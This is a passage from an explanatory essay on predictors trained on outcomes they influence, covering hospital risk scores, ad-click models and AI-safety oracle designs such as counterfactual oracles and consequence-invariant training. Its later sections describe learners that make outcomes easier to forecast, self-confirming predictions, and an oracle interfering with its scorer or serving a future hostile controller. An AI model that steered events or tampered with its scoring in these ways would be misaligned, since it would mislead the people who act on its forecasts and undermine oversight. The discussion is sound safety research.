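| 50 | 6.9 points | 10 | 5.4% | 22 | 32 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 20 | 1.5% | 6 | 26 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 40 | 0.15% | 1 | 41 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 80 | under 0.01% | 0 | 80 |

So about 100 patients would be the best number here. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe when a best number exists and how to estimate it, and demonstrate the method on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A real hospital would need more than 100 patients, because its score covers many kinds of patient and each kind needs its own estimate.

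Unscored patients still get ordinary care, so the 40% is their risk under that care, not their risk without treatment. If doctors have learned from a year of alerts to spot the dangerous pattern themselves, they will also treat some unscored patients early, and the estimate will come out below 40%. That estimate would be too low for a ward that has never had the score, though it would be accurate for doctors who have used it.

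### The ethical objection

A hospital that leaves some patients unscored knowingly denies sick people something it believes is useful. In the example, 40 of them come to harm so that the hospital can keep its software accurate, and the benefit goes to later patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) assesses the practice against the main principles of medical ethics, including doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' autonomy and treating them fairly. It also discusses informed consent, truth-telling and clinical equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which option is better.

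Equipoise, the usual defence of randomised trials, applies best here when a score is old and treatments have changed, so that nobody knows whether the alerts still help. The defence is weakest in the example, where everyone knows that the treatment halves the risk. If the alerts no longer help, the unscored group loses nothing. If they help a great deal, the difference between a 40% and a 20% risk will show up early and the hospital can end the experiment. The objection to leaving patients unscored is strongest when the unscored group is permanent and the score plainly works.

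Future patients also matter. Stopping the alerts by mistake causes 400 additional bad outcomes in one year, ten times as many as leaving a group of 200 patients unscored. But this justifies having an unscored group only if the hospital would otherwise retrain on outcomes the alerts had influenced. The hospital could instead keep the old score, which causes no additional bad outcomes until the relationship between patients' data and their risk changes.

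A hospital can also get such labels without taking a score away from anyone. If it introduces the score ward by ward, it can collect labels from the wards that don't have the score yet. It can also use labels from other hospitals without a score, if their patients are similar enough. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for decisions that doctors made without access to AI predictions, and for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Only evidence from those treated patients could correct the ECMO model, but doctors presumably choose to treat the patients who look strongest, so the problem of frailty remains.

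### When a hospital has to use influenced labels

The recent outcomes that a hospital has in large numbers come from scored patients. The score has influenced those outcomes, so this is the first case in which the available labels are the wrong ones for the decision. Whether the hospital must train on them depends on two things it controls before any drift occurs.

If the hospital leaves some patients unscored, it has recent labels that the score did not influence, so the third step of the argument for influenced outcomes fails. If it records treatment well, it still trains on influenced labels, but it can attribute the difference in outcomes to the treatment instead of the patient, as far as the assumptions above hold. Strict consequence-invariant training would allow the first remedy but might not allow the second, because the outcomes of treated patients still affect the weights.

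A hospital that has done neither can keep the old score and accept its errors, use labels from hospitals that have no score, or refit on labels the score has influenced and hope that the influence is small. For a system like CHARTwatch, where about one correct alert in ten changes the outcome, refitting once may be tolerable. In the worked example, refitting once would harm 200 patients a year.

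## Advertising clicks: constant training on outcomes the system shapes

Advertising companies use predictors to estimate whether someone will click an ad, and they retrain them every day or every few minutes, whereas a hospital might refit its risk score once a year. Most of the clicks in the training data are on ads that the same predictors selected. If any predictors in use today have to train on outcomes they influence, ad-click predictors should be among them.

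### Why click predictors go out of date within days

A search engine gets paid for an ad only when somebody clicks it (Google, 2013), so it needs the probability of a click to decide which ad to show. Suppose one advertiser offers $2 a click for an ad that 1% of people click, and another offers 50 cents for an ad that 5% click. The first ad earns an average of 2 cents per showing and the second 2.5 cents. If the predictor forecasts 2% for the first ad, the search engine values it at 4 cents and shows it, earning half a cent less per showing than it would from the second ad.

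The inputs describe the user, the ad and the page, and the label records whether the user clicked. Training usually minimises the log loss, which is −ln(p) if the model forecasts a click with probability p and the user clicks, and −ln(1 − p) if the user doesn't. Like squared error, the log loss is lowest on average when p is the true probability. Engineers often divide it by the log loss of always forecasting the average click rate. They call this ratio normalized entropy, and lower is better.

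Advertising systems began to update their predictors on incoming clicks around 2008 to 2010. *Automatic Historical Feature Generation through Tree-based Method in Ads Prediction* (2020) attributes this to the rapid growth of data, so drift seems not to have been the main reason. But the predictors did go out of date quickly. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Facebook's engineers trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the next six days. The error grew with the delay, and they estimated that retraining daily instead of weekly would cut normalized entropy by about 1%.

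ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tested shorter intervals. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on five days of public ad-click data. They then went through the next two days in steps, having the model predict each step's clicks before training on them. The scores are AUC in percent for ranking clicked ads above unclicked ones.

| Time between updates | With updates | Without updates | Gain |
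|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| About 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| About 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gave about two thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous updating raised AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. That gain is far larger, but it can't be compared with those in the table because Liu and colleagues don't give the age of the baseline model.

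Companies have since shortened the delay further. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a ByteDance model's accuracy falling between updates and jumping back after each one. The paper's system trains on the machines that make the forecasts, and was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than systems that copy changed weights from elsewhere. *Memory Layer* (2026) describes a recommender that cut the delay for information about individual items from about five minutes to about twenty seconds.

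### New ads and changing tastes

These gains come from correcting both stale knowledge and mapping drift. Most of a click predictor's weights are embeddings, which are lists of numbers, one for each user and each ad. A new ad's embedding starts out random and becomes informative only after the system shows the ad to people and records their clicks. Until then the predictor has stale knowledge, because it can match pizza lovers with pizza ads but has no information that this ad is for pizza. Mapping drift would occur if people lost interest in pizza ads every January, so that the same user and ad produced fewer clicks.

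The first effect must be large, because ads don't last long. In *Enhancing Embedding Representation Stability in Recommendation Systems with Semantic ID*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that half of the ads in Meta's system disappeared within six days and an equal number of new ones replaced them. A week-old model therefore has no embedding for about half of the current ads. Some of Facebook's 1% gain from daily retraining probably came from this, but the comparison can't show how much.

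Monolith's update schedule also suggests that information about individual ads and users goes out of date fastest. ByteDance copied newly trained embeddings to the live service every minute but copied the weights shared by all users and ads only once a day, and saw no conspicuous loss from the delay. This evidence is weak because the users' embeddings also contain their changing tastes.

Clicks have usually supplied the missing information about new ads because they arrive automatically and reflect things a description misses, such as an irritating photograph. But they accumulate slowly. If 1% of people click an ad, the standard error of its estimated click rate is 0.3 percentage points after 1,000 showings and 0.1 after 10,000. Most ads are never shown that often. At Meta, 94% of ads together receive only a quarter of all showings. The embeddings of such ads are noisy, and two identical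 copies of one ad can get different forecasts because their ID numbers differ.

### Describing ads by their content

A model that uses an ad's text and picture can recognise a pizza ad before anyone has clicked it. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this helps on a simplified version of Meta's ad-ranking model. One version gave every ad its own embedding. Another, like many real systems, saved memory by having random groups of about three ads share an embedding. A third, called Semantic ID, grouped ads by content, from broad categories such as food down to finer ones such as pizza. They trained each version on four days of data and tested it on the next six hours, separating ads that had appeared in training from those that had not. The table gives normalized entropy.

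| Ads in the test | Random groups | One embedding per ad | Grouped by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 0.8263 | 0.8261 | 0.8260 |
| New | 0.8352 | 0.8345 | 0.8318 |
| All | 0.8266 | 0.8265 | 0.8262 |

Grouping ads by content lowered the error by 0.33% on new ads and 0.02% on familiar ones, compared with giving each ad its own embedding. Judging by the overall scores, new ads made up about 4% of the test but accounted for roughly half of the improvement. Grouping by content also closed about a third of the gap in error between new and familiar ads. Closing the rest may require click data, or new ads may be inherently harder to predict.

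Another result suggests that what a model learns about kinds of ads stays useful for weeks. Training on twenty days of data instead of four lowered the error by 0.23% when ads were grouped by content and by 0.18% when they were grouped at random. Old clicks help more when the embedding trained on them still represents the same kind of ad.

In *IDProxy*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model that can also read images to produce an embedding for each new post on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network with over 300 million users. This raised AUC by 0.23% to 0.32% for posts less than a day old and by 0.12% to 0.15% overall. In their offline tests, the finished system raised AUC by 0.14%, while simpler ways of adding content raised it by only 0.015% to 0.02%. The small gains from simpler methods may be why companies relied on clicks for so long. *PinCLIP* (2026) reports that content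 embeddings raised the click rate on Pinterest's ads by 5.0% and the number of clicks on ads less than two weeks old by 8.7%.

These systems still depend on clicks, but mostly those on other items. Zhang and colleagues trained their content model to reproduce embeddings that the ranking model had learned from older, widely read posts. The first clicks on a new post therefore matter less, but the older clicks came from posts that an earlier predictor had selected.

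### Stale inputs and stale weights

The Russian search company Yandex measured the effects of two kinds of ageing in one ad-ranking system, described in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026). A large model condenses each user's history of up to 8,192 events into a summary, which a smaller model combines with the latest events when the user loads a page. The system improved log loss per click over Yandex's existing ad predictor. Using summaries that were five days old reduced that improvement by 0.38 percentage points, and using a large model last trained six months earlier reduced it by 3.40 points.

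They conclude that regular retraining matters much more than fresh summaries. That may be right for a company choosing between those two delays, but the delays differ in length. Per day of age, the old summaries lost about four times as many points as the old weights (0.076 against 0.019). The summaries are inputs, so refreshing them requires no training. In the paper's other tests on search ads, the full improvement was about 12 to 15 points, so a model with six-month-old weights and fresh inputs would keep roughly three quarters of it. However, the existing predictor around the model was presumably up to date and may have hidden some of the loss from the old weights.

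None of these tests isolates changing tastes. Zheng and colleagues separated new ads from familiar ones but tested the model immediately after training, before tastes had time to change. A test would come much closer if it froze the model for a month and measured how much its error grew on only the ads in its training data.

### How the predictor selects its own labels

A new ad that the predictor underrates may never be seen. Suppose 6% of people would click it, but the predictor forecasts 2% for it and 4% for each competing ad. The company shows the competitors, collects no clicks on the new ad, and never finds out that 2% was wrong. If the predictor had overrated the ad, the company would have shown it often and quickly corrected the forecast. So the errors that remain are mostly underestimates, as with the patients who never received ECMO.

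People also click the top ad more often, whatever it advertises. Yandex therefore trains its model with each past ad's position as an input, then predicts each candidate's click probability as if it were in the top position. Together with a higher learning rate, this added 4 points to the improvement in log loss, the largest gain from any change to the training procedure. The method assumes that the other inputs capture why some ads were shown at the top. If they don't, the model attributes some of an ad's quality to its position.

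Randomised display avoids that assumption. The company picks the ads at random on a small share of page views, so forecasts don't affect which ads people see on those views. A milder version gives every ad a known chance of appearing and weights each result by the inverse of that chance. If an ad has a 1% chance of appearing on a certain kind of page, each appearance there counts a hundred times, which makes up for its absence from the other ninety-nine pages.

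If 1% of the ads shown are chosen at random and get half as many clicks as selected ones, the company loses 0.5% of its clicks. For comparison, Meta considered a 0.15% improvement in its main online measure significant. The random data also accumulates slowly. With 10 million showings a day and 1,000 ads, each ad gets 100 random showings a day, so estimating a 4% click rate to within half a point takes about fifteen days. By then, most of the ads are gone, so random data is more useful for learning about kinds of ads than about single ones.

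Swapping an ad for a similar one loses fewer clicks than swapping it for an unrelated one. In a live test at Meta, Zheng and colleagues randomly replaced some of the ads selected for users with others from the same content group. The replacements got fewer clicks, but the loss shrank as the groups became narrower. However, a company that only swaps pizza ads for other pizza ads won't discover that a user would rather see shoe ads.

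### What randomised display cannot correct

Seeing an ad repeatedly may also change what people like. Suppose 2% of a group would click gambling ads, and after a month of seeing many of them, 3% do. A randomised test in the second month would measure the 3% correctly, but the forecasts used to select ads in the first month helped cause the increase.

The exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after seeing it repeatedly. *SimUSER* (2025) reproduced it with fifty simulated film viewers run by a language model. When the recommender offered only action and horror films, the simulated viewers gave those genres higher ratings, particularly after twenty pages of recommendations. This is weak evidence about people, because the language model was trained on text about the exposure effect. Narrowing recommendations aren't good evidence of changed tastes either. *Influence of Recommender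 Systems on Users* (2024) points out that bias can appear even when tastes stay fixed.

A field experiment comes closer to showing the full loop in real users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studied users whom a platform had randomly selected to see a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good. The campaign changed what they did on the platform, the recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and they remained more engaged after the campaign ended. Because the campaign, not the predictor, started the change, the experiment shows how training can prolong an influence but does not measure the size of the predictor's own influence.

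To measure changed tastes, a company has to randomise people instead of page views and keep some of them away from personalised ranking for months, like the unscored patients. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes such a comparison at the furniture retailer Wayfair, where 95% of customers got personalised recommendations and 5% got popular products. The personalised group searched and clicked more and was more likely to buy. They may simply have found what they already wanted more easily. To check whether their tastes had changed, Wayfair would have to switch both groups to the same display afterwards and see whether their choices still differed.

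### Learners that exploit their influence

A predictor scored on accuracy can raise its score by forecasting better or by making people easier to forecast. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training leads a predictor to do the second. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training, and "revealed" if it would.

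Their simplest test has a learner forecast two numbers, A and B, that vary randomly around 0. If the forecast for B is above 0.5, A will be exactly 0 at the next step. The best honest forecast for both numbers is 0, which gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step if each has a variance of 1. Always forecasting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the error on B but removes the error on A, for a total of about 1.25.

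Ordinary gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts each forecast only to reduce the current error, and a forecast of 0.5 for B increases that error. The benefit of that forecast comes a step later, so it isn't part of the calculation.

The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. Several learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the algorithm replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies the settings. A learner whose forecast for B happens to be above 0.5 has a smaller total error, so the algorithm copies it. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. The training objective was the same throughout.

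In the second test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but lowers the next step's score by a full point.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

A learner that optimises only the current reward should defect, so defecting counts as passing the test. Learners trained by a simple reinforcement method passed. They often failed with the addition of either population-based training or a second layer of reinforcement learning that rewarded the total over several steps.

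Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, failed in three of five runs in one experiment without an outer layer of training. A learner that seldom changes its behaviour mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperation then looks better on average, although it earns a lower reward at any single step. A click predictor could make a similar mistake if it kept showing people the same kind of ad until they grew to like it, and training then credited the later clicks to the ad.

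The third environment imitates a news site. Users of different types click on different topics, and showing users a topic always increases their interest in it. How often they return depends on how well the top article suits them. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, changed users' interests more, and changed the mix of users faster. But this held only for recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

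Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Each learner moves between separate copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any change it makes. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, except with ten learners and the shortest interval, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site.

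### From toy environments to advertising companies

Such experiments show that a training method can reward influence even when the designers never changed the score, so the whole procedure needs checking, including the tuning. They cannot show how often this happens in real systems or how much harm it does. The researchers built the influence into the news site, and in the number test a learner only has to move one forecast past 0.5. A real advertising system has billions of weights, and its effect on anyone's tastes may be too weak and too slow for training to pick up.

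Most of the click predictors described here train by gradient descent on clicks, the kind of training that passed. But the companies also run an outer loop. Yandex, Xiaohongshu and Pinterest all judged their new models by live tests on users, and a model that makes its users more willing to click during the test gets a better result. This reward is more direct than in the toy environments, because these models are scored on clicks and revenue rather than accuracy. But the selection pressure is much weaker, since a company runs far fewer live tests than population-based training runs rounds. Even so, consequence-invariant training would rule out choosing a new model this way.

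### Whether the companies have to train on influenced clicks

Keeping up with changing tastes does seem to require recent evidence of what people like, but some of it can come from outside ads. When Yandex added clicks on ordinary search results to users' histories, its improvement in log loss rose from 8.5 to 11 points. The ad predictor did not select those results, so its influence on them should be small.

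Recent clicks can also be inputs. Suppose an ad's content suggests a click rate of 3%, and past experience suggests giving that estimate as much influence as about 200 showings. If the ad then gets 50 clicks in 1,000 showings, the new estimate is (6 + 50)/1,200, or 4.7%. A predictor with frozen weights can use that running count, much as the railway's predictor used recent delays. As with the flu estimates, earlier forecasts still influence the data, but training no longer rewards that influence. Yandex's results with six-month-old weights indicate that freezing makes predictions less accurate, though by an amount that a company could accept.

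To train the weights themselves, a company could use randomised clicks from users who had never had personalised ads. The predictor would not have chosen the ads those users saw, and it would have had little effect on their tastes. But the company would be training on only 1% of its data, and showing random ads would lose 0.5% of clicks. For a company that earns $100 billion a year from ads, the lost clicks would cost $500 million a year, before counting the loss in accuracy.

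The advertising case does not support the full argument for influenced outcomes. The second step mostly holds, since many of the ads are newer than the predictor, but the third and fourth hold only because companies choose the cheapest and most profitable labels. They will probably keep doing so without outside pressure, because a company that stopped training on influenced clicks would earn less than rivals that continued. A less accurate click predictor mainly loses money, so the harm is smaller than with a hospital score, where lost accuracy can lead to deaths.

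## Oracle designs that limit what the predictor learns from

Advertising companies train on influenced clicks because those clicks are cheap and plentiful. Some safety researchers have designed systems that would deliberately give up such data. They usually start from an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. Two designs keep an oracle up to date in different ways. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in the 2017 paper that contains the profit-forecast example. It keeps learning after deployment, but only from answers nobody saw. Bengio and colleagues designed a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset, and its developers replace it when it gets too old.

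### Learning only from answers nobody saw

On the railway, a counterfactual oracle would forecast the chance of a delay on every storm morning, and a random draw would decide whether anyone sees the forecast. On most days the operator receives it and the oracle is not updated. On the other days the software hides the forecast until the trains have run, then scores it against the result and adjusts the oracle's weights. The oracle therefore learns only from forecasts that could not have changed the results they are scored on.

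In the profit example, the company earns 6 when nobody publishes a forecast. Withheld forecasts teach the oracle to answer 6, whereas ordinary retraining drove the answer up to 10.5. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, writes the condition behind this as

P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′),

where o is the next observation, h is the history so far, e is the erasure of the answer, and p and p′ are any two answers the oracle might give. In words, an erased answer makes no difference to what happens. The oracle then always answers as if its answer will be erased, even when people are about to read it. Armstrong adds that comparing this answer with the one the oracle gives without that assumption shows how far the forecast could move the outcome. For the company, the two answers are 6 and 10.5.

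When somebody publishes the forecast of 6, the company earns 7.8, so the forecast is wrong for everyone who reads it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions for this reason, since a person who has read the answer is not in the world where nobody reads it. How much this matters depends on the use. A railway operator deciding whether to call in extra staff wants to know how many trains will be late if he does nothing, and days when the forecast is withheld show that. But an investor who wants to know what the company will earn is told what it would earn if nobody read the forecast.

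Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in machine learning terms as ordinary supervised training that never stops and uses a random subset of cases. Because the cases are drawn after the forecasts are made, the predictor can't identify the training cases in advance and treat them differently. Wei Dai writes that such an oracle "can eventually adjust to any distributional shift". He also warns that one built with current techniques "might perform very badly, possibly in a malign way" while it is still adjusting, so it matters how long the adjustment takes.

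### How long the adjustment takes

Suppose the railway needs 1,000 storm forecasts a month across all its lines and withholds 2% of them, which gives it 20 labels. One month's labels are enough to detect that new drains have cut the rate of late trains from 60% to 20%, because about 4 of the 20 trains will be late instead of 12. Suppose an analyst decides that the rate has fallen whenever 7 or fewer are late. The analyst will be wrong 2% of the time if the rate is still 60%, and 3% of the time if it is now 20%.

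Twenty labels aren't enough to distinguish 20% from 25%, though, because the expected numbers of late trains are 4 and 5. If she decides on 20% when 4 or fewer are late and on 25% otherwise, she will be wrong 37% of the time when the rate is 20% and 41% of the time when it is 25%. This table shows roughly how many labels she needs to bring both error rates down to 5%.

| Rates to tell apart | Labels needed | Time at 20 labels a month |
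|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 13 | under a month |
| 20% and 30% | 200 | 10 months |
| 20% and 25% | 750 | 3 years |
| 20% and 22% | 4,500 | 19 years |

When learning is slow, mistakes usually matter little. Forecasting 25% when the truth is 20% adds 0.0025 to the squared error, while forecasting 60% adds 0.16. Rare dangers are an exception. It takes about 1,550 labels, or six and a half years, to tell a 2% risk of derailment from a 1% risk, and that difference matters a great deal to the operator.

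If the rate keeps changing, the oracle may never catch up. Suppose the rate of late trains falls by one point every month. The last six months supply 120 labels, and their average has a standard error of 4.5 points. The average is also about 3 points too high, because the labels are three months old on average. A longer window would use older labels and a shorter one would give a noisier average. Unless the oracle also learns the trend, its typical error therefore stays at about 5 points, which is good enough for most purposes.

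These figures assume that all 20 labels help estimate one rate. If the 1,000 forecasts covered fifty unrelated kinds of question, each kind would get one label every two and a half months. Meanwhile people would act on the other 980 forecasts. The railway could withhold more forecasts whenever the first few labels look odd. Withholding 20% of the forecasts would give 200 labels a month, enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 25% in about four months.

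### Costly, rare and repeated questions

Withholding a useful forecast means losing its benefit. In the earlier example, extra staff cut the rate of late trains on storm days from 60% to 30%, so withholding 20 forecasts a month makes about 6 more trains late, and withholding 200 makes about 60 more late. The hospital with unscored patients faces the same trade-off, with much more at stake.

An oracle learns more slowly about rare questions. Suppose a finance ministry asks ten times a year whether a particular bank is about to fail. At 2%, the oracle gets one label every five years on average, and there is a 13% chance that it gets none in a decade. The ministry would least like to go without an answer to questions like these. A published answer could also easily change the result, so the oracle learns most slowly about the cases it influences most. It can learn something from historical questions,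 but those may be out of date.

Rubi and Johannes, in an AI Alignment Forum post about how an oracle could generalise from its training, point out that the operators will probably want every question answered and will rephrase the ones that weren't. If each rewording has its own 2% chance of being withheld, 98% of the withheld questions that someone asks once more will get a published answer. The labels for those questions then come from a world in which people read the oracle's forecast. The operators could instead withhold every forecast about a chosen event, but somebody would have to decide which questions are about the same event. A forecast of interest rates, for example, might reveal much of a withheld forecast about a bank.

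Rubi and Johannes also describe what happens when OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and both ask about semiconductor prices. When one oracle's forecast is hidden, the other's is usually visible. In the profit example, suppose two firms each use an oracle to forecast the company's profit, and investors who see only one forecast react to it as they would to both. Both oracles start at 6. When the first firm withholds its forecast, investors still see the second firm's 6, so the profit is 7.8 and the first oracle learns to answer 7.8. The second oracle does the same. The next labels are 8.88 and then 9.53, and both oracles settle at 10.5. They reach the same value as ordinary retraining, even though each learned only from occasions when its own forecast was hidden.

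The firms could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that both stay silent on the same 2% of occasions. With separate draws they would both be silent on only one occasion in 2,500.

The design also depends on the software that scores the withheld forecasts. Wei Dai first argued that self-confirming predictions can't happen if only a simple automatic scorer sees the forecast, but he later changed his mind. In the comments, Alex Turner had objected that the scorer is a physical system that a capable enough predictor might interfere with. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent does not train a predictor to do that, so the danger would have to come from goals the predictor had picked up in some other way. Wei Dai lists a related worry that an oracle may predict that a hostile government or AI will one day control its training signal, and may give answers that benefit that controller.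 This worry applies only if the oracle will be trained further.

### Training on a fixed dataset

In their Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset before training begins. The central predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explanation from LawZero, where Bengio and several co-authors work, gives the example of a 5% chance of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

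The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The developers start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might work, and then raise the probability of each possibility that explains the dataset well and lower that of the others. The prior and the dataset completely determine the posterior. No real computer can calculate it exactly, so training produces an approximation, and many approximations are about equally good. The developers need to make sure that nothing in training favours approximations that steer events.

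Consequence-invariant training is meant to limit what the predictor learns from. The training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. The ban covers actual, predicted and desired consequences, so it rules out rewards for good effects as well as bad ones. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who wants to predict the World Cup correctly. He could forecast that Brazil will lose and then play badly to make the forecast come true.

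The predictor still loses accuracy if it wrongly answers "What would happen if the oracle published 60%?", but the training signal doesn't depend on whether the consequence is welcome.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. Their definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled copy alike, so that each update is as likely after the relabelling as before. Training that rewards a predictor for making the coin land heads is not consequence-invariant, because the swap would turn the reward into one for tails.

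One of their examples shows what this would rule out in a finished predictor. A marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range matches the results, so the results can't show which forecast is right. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor must forecast a 50% chance of a move to the right at position 0, and if it forecasts 70% at −2, it must forecast 30% at +2. It can't steer the marker to +3 from both −2 and +2, because that would take forecasts above 50% at both positions. It could still hold the marker near 0, because pushing towards the middle from both sides is symmetrical.

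So the protection depends on which symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and concede that the property is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. They require only that training be invariant, because a partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors. They leave the exact relation between the informal requirement and the formal one to future work.

### What new data repairs

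The predictor starts going out of date when its dataset closes. The design keeps the consequences of its answers out of the training run that produced it. If people observe those consequences later, the developers may add them to a larger dataset as ordinary records and train a successor on it.

New documents can reach the existing predictor much sooner as inputs. Like the training data, they are first sorted into established facts, such as measurements, and things that somebody said. A news page that names Luis Enrique as coach of PSG would enter as a statement by that newspaper, and the predictor would estimate how likely it is to be true. Updating stale knowledge therefore doesn't require a new dataset, although that would also work.

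For mapping drift, it matters less than in the other cases whether evidence arrives as an input or as training data. An exact posterior gives the same answer whether recent delays are in the dataset or in the question, because it uses both in the same way. Suppose the dataset implies a 1% chance that a line's late-train rate on storm days has fallen from 60% to 20%. Two late trains in ten storm days are 28 times as likely at the lower rate, so they raise that chance to 22%, and the forecast falls only to 51%. If an engineers' bulletin about new drains had already raised the chance to 50%, the same ten days would raise it to 97%, and the forecast would fall to 21%. A real predictor only approximates this reasoning. It may handle ten delays in a question well but ten thousand badly, in which case its developers have to retrain it.

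Bengio and colleagues also assume that the causes behind every future event already operated somewhere in the past. If so, the most basic relations never drift, and apparent mapping drift always comes from a hidden context. This is plausible for physics but helps less with predicting people. Voters can become quicker to throw out governments without any change in the laws of nature, and the predictor still needs polls or election results to detect the shift.

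Frequent retraining may also add risk. By the paper's main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, but nobody can calculate them yet, and the theorem covers only one predictor at a time. If each training run independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a dangerous predictor, monthly retraining for ten years would have an 11% chance of producing at least one.

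### Text written after deployment

A successor's dataset includes text written after people began reading the old predictor's forecasts. For most topics, those forecasts should have very little effect on the events described. If forecasts reach people who can act on them for one event in a hundred, and change the chance of those events by 10 percentage points, the average frequency of events in the text changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the affected events are the ones people ask about, which the successor will have to forecast.

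Some of this influence is visible in the data. If an article quotes the old predictor's forecast of 60%, the dataset records the forecast as somebody's statement, so the successor can learn from the article without treating 60% as true. This is safer than self-labelling, in which the old model's outputs become the new model's answers. The influence is harder to detect when an article reports fewer delays but doesn't mention that the operator had read a forecast and called in staff. The successor could easily learn, wrongly, that storms had become less of a problem.

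The remedy is to record every released forecast next to the outcome, as a hospital should record treatment. Forecasts are easier to account for in one respect, because they depend only on the predictor's inputs and weights, which the developers have, whereas doctors may treat patients for reasons missing from the records. To separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the inputs, developers still need similar cases in which the forecast differed. Successive versions of the predictor supply some of these cases, and randomly withholding forecasts would supply better ones.

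Historical text contains no cases in which this predictor's own forecast changed the result. Rubi and Johannes warn that it's unclear how an oracle trained only on such text will behave once people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a forecast affects its own outcome and adding the results to the dataset. They would also mark each released forecast as an intervention, so that the predictor learns how forecasts change later events without treating them as evidence about earlier ones.

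### Evidence, selection and scoring

Outcomes from after deployment can affect a predictor's development in several ways, and the moving marker shows how much it matters which one is used. Suppose the old predictor always published a 50% chance of a move to the right, so the marker moved left and right equally often. The developers are considering two replacements, one that always forecasts 50% and one that always forecasts 75%. These are the replacements' expected squared errors.

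| Candidate | On records from the old predictor's time | In live use |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 75% | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |

On the records, the 75% candidate is worse because it is wrong about what happened. In live use, it scores better because its forecasts come true and the marker becomes more predictable. A company that picks successors by live accuracy will choose the candidate that pushes the marker to the right, even if nobody wanted the marker there. Consequence-invariant training rules out this way of choosing. The paper excludes choosing between saved versions by errors measured after deployment, and it doesn't let deployment outcomes shape the choice of future predictors.

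If the successor instead learns from the same events as evidence, it trains on moves that are already over, so it cannot change them and gains nothing by causing one move instead of another. It can still inherit the old predictor's influence. If the old predictor had always published 75%, three in four recorded moves would be to the right, and the 75% candidate would beat the 50% candidate on them too. Giving the candidates the released forecast as an input removes most of this problem, provided that the records contain more than one forecast. A candidate that has learned that the marker follows the published figure will be right about the records and about any new forecast.

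Developers can also score the predictor on the forecasts it has just released, as advertising companies do. Ordinary gradient descent compares each forecast with the outcome and ignores the forecast's effect on it. In the marker example, any forecast from 25% to 75% is right on average, so the weight updates have no consistent direction and the forecast wanders. By contrast, a reinforcement method that tries different forecasts and keeps those with the smallest errors moves towards 25% or 75%, where the marker is easiest to predict. Population-based training produced the same rewarded influence in the toy environments. Bengio and colleagues exclude both methods because the training signal comes from the predictor's own released outputs.

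The counterfactual oracle falls between these cases. Its withheld forecasts don't affect events, so scoring them doesn't reward the oracle for influencing events through those forecasts. But forecasts published earlier may have affected what happened on the day of a withheld forecast, and the oracle learns continuously during deployment instead of waiting for a new dataset. Read strictly, the requirement would probably also bar developers from choosing between versions of the oracle by their live errors on withheld forecasts, although that would be much safer than choosing by their errors on published ones.

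### When a forecast has to allow for its own effect

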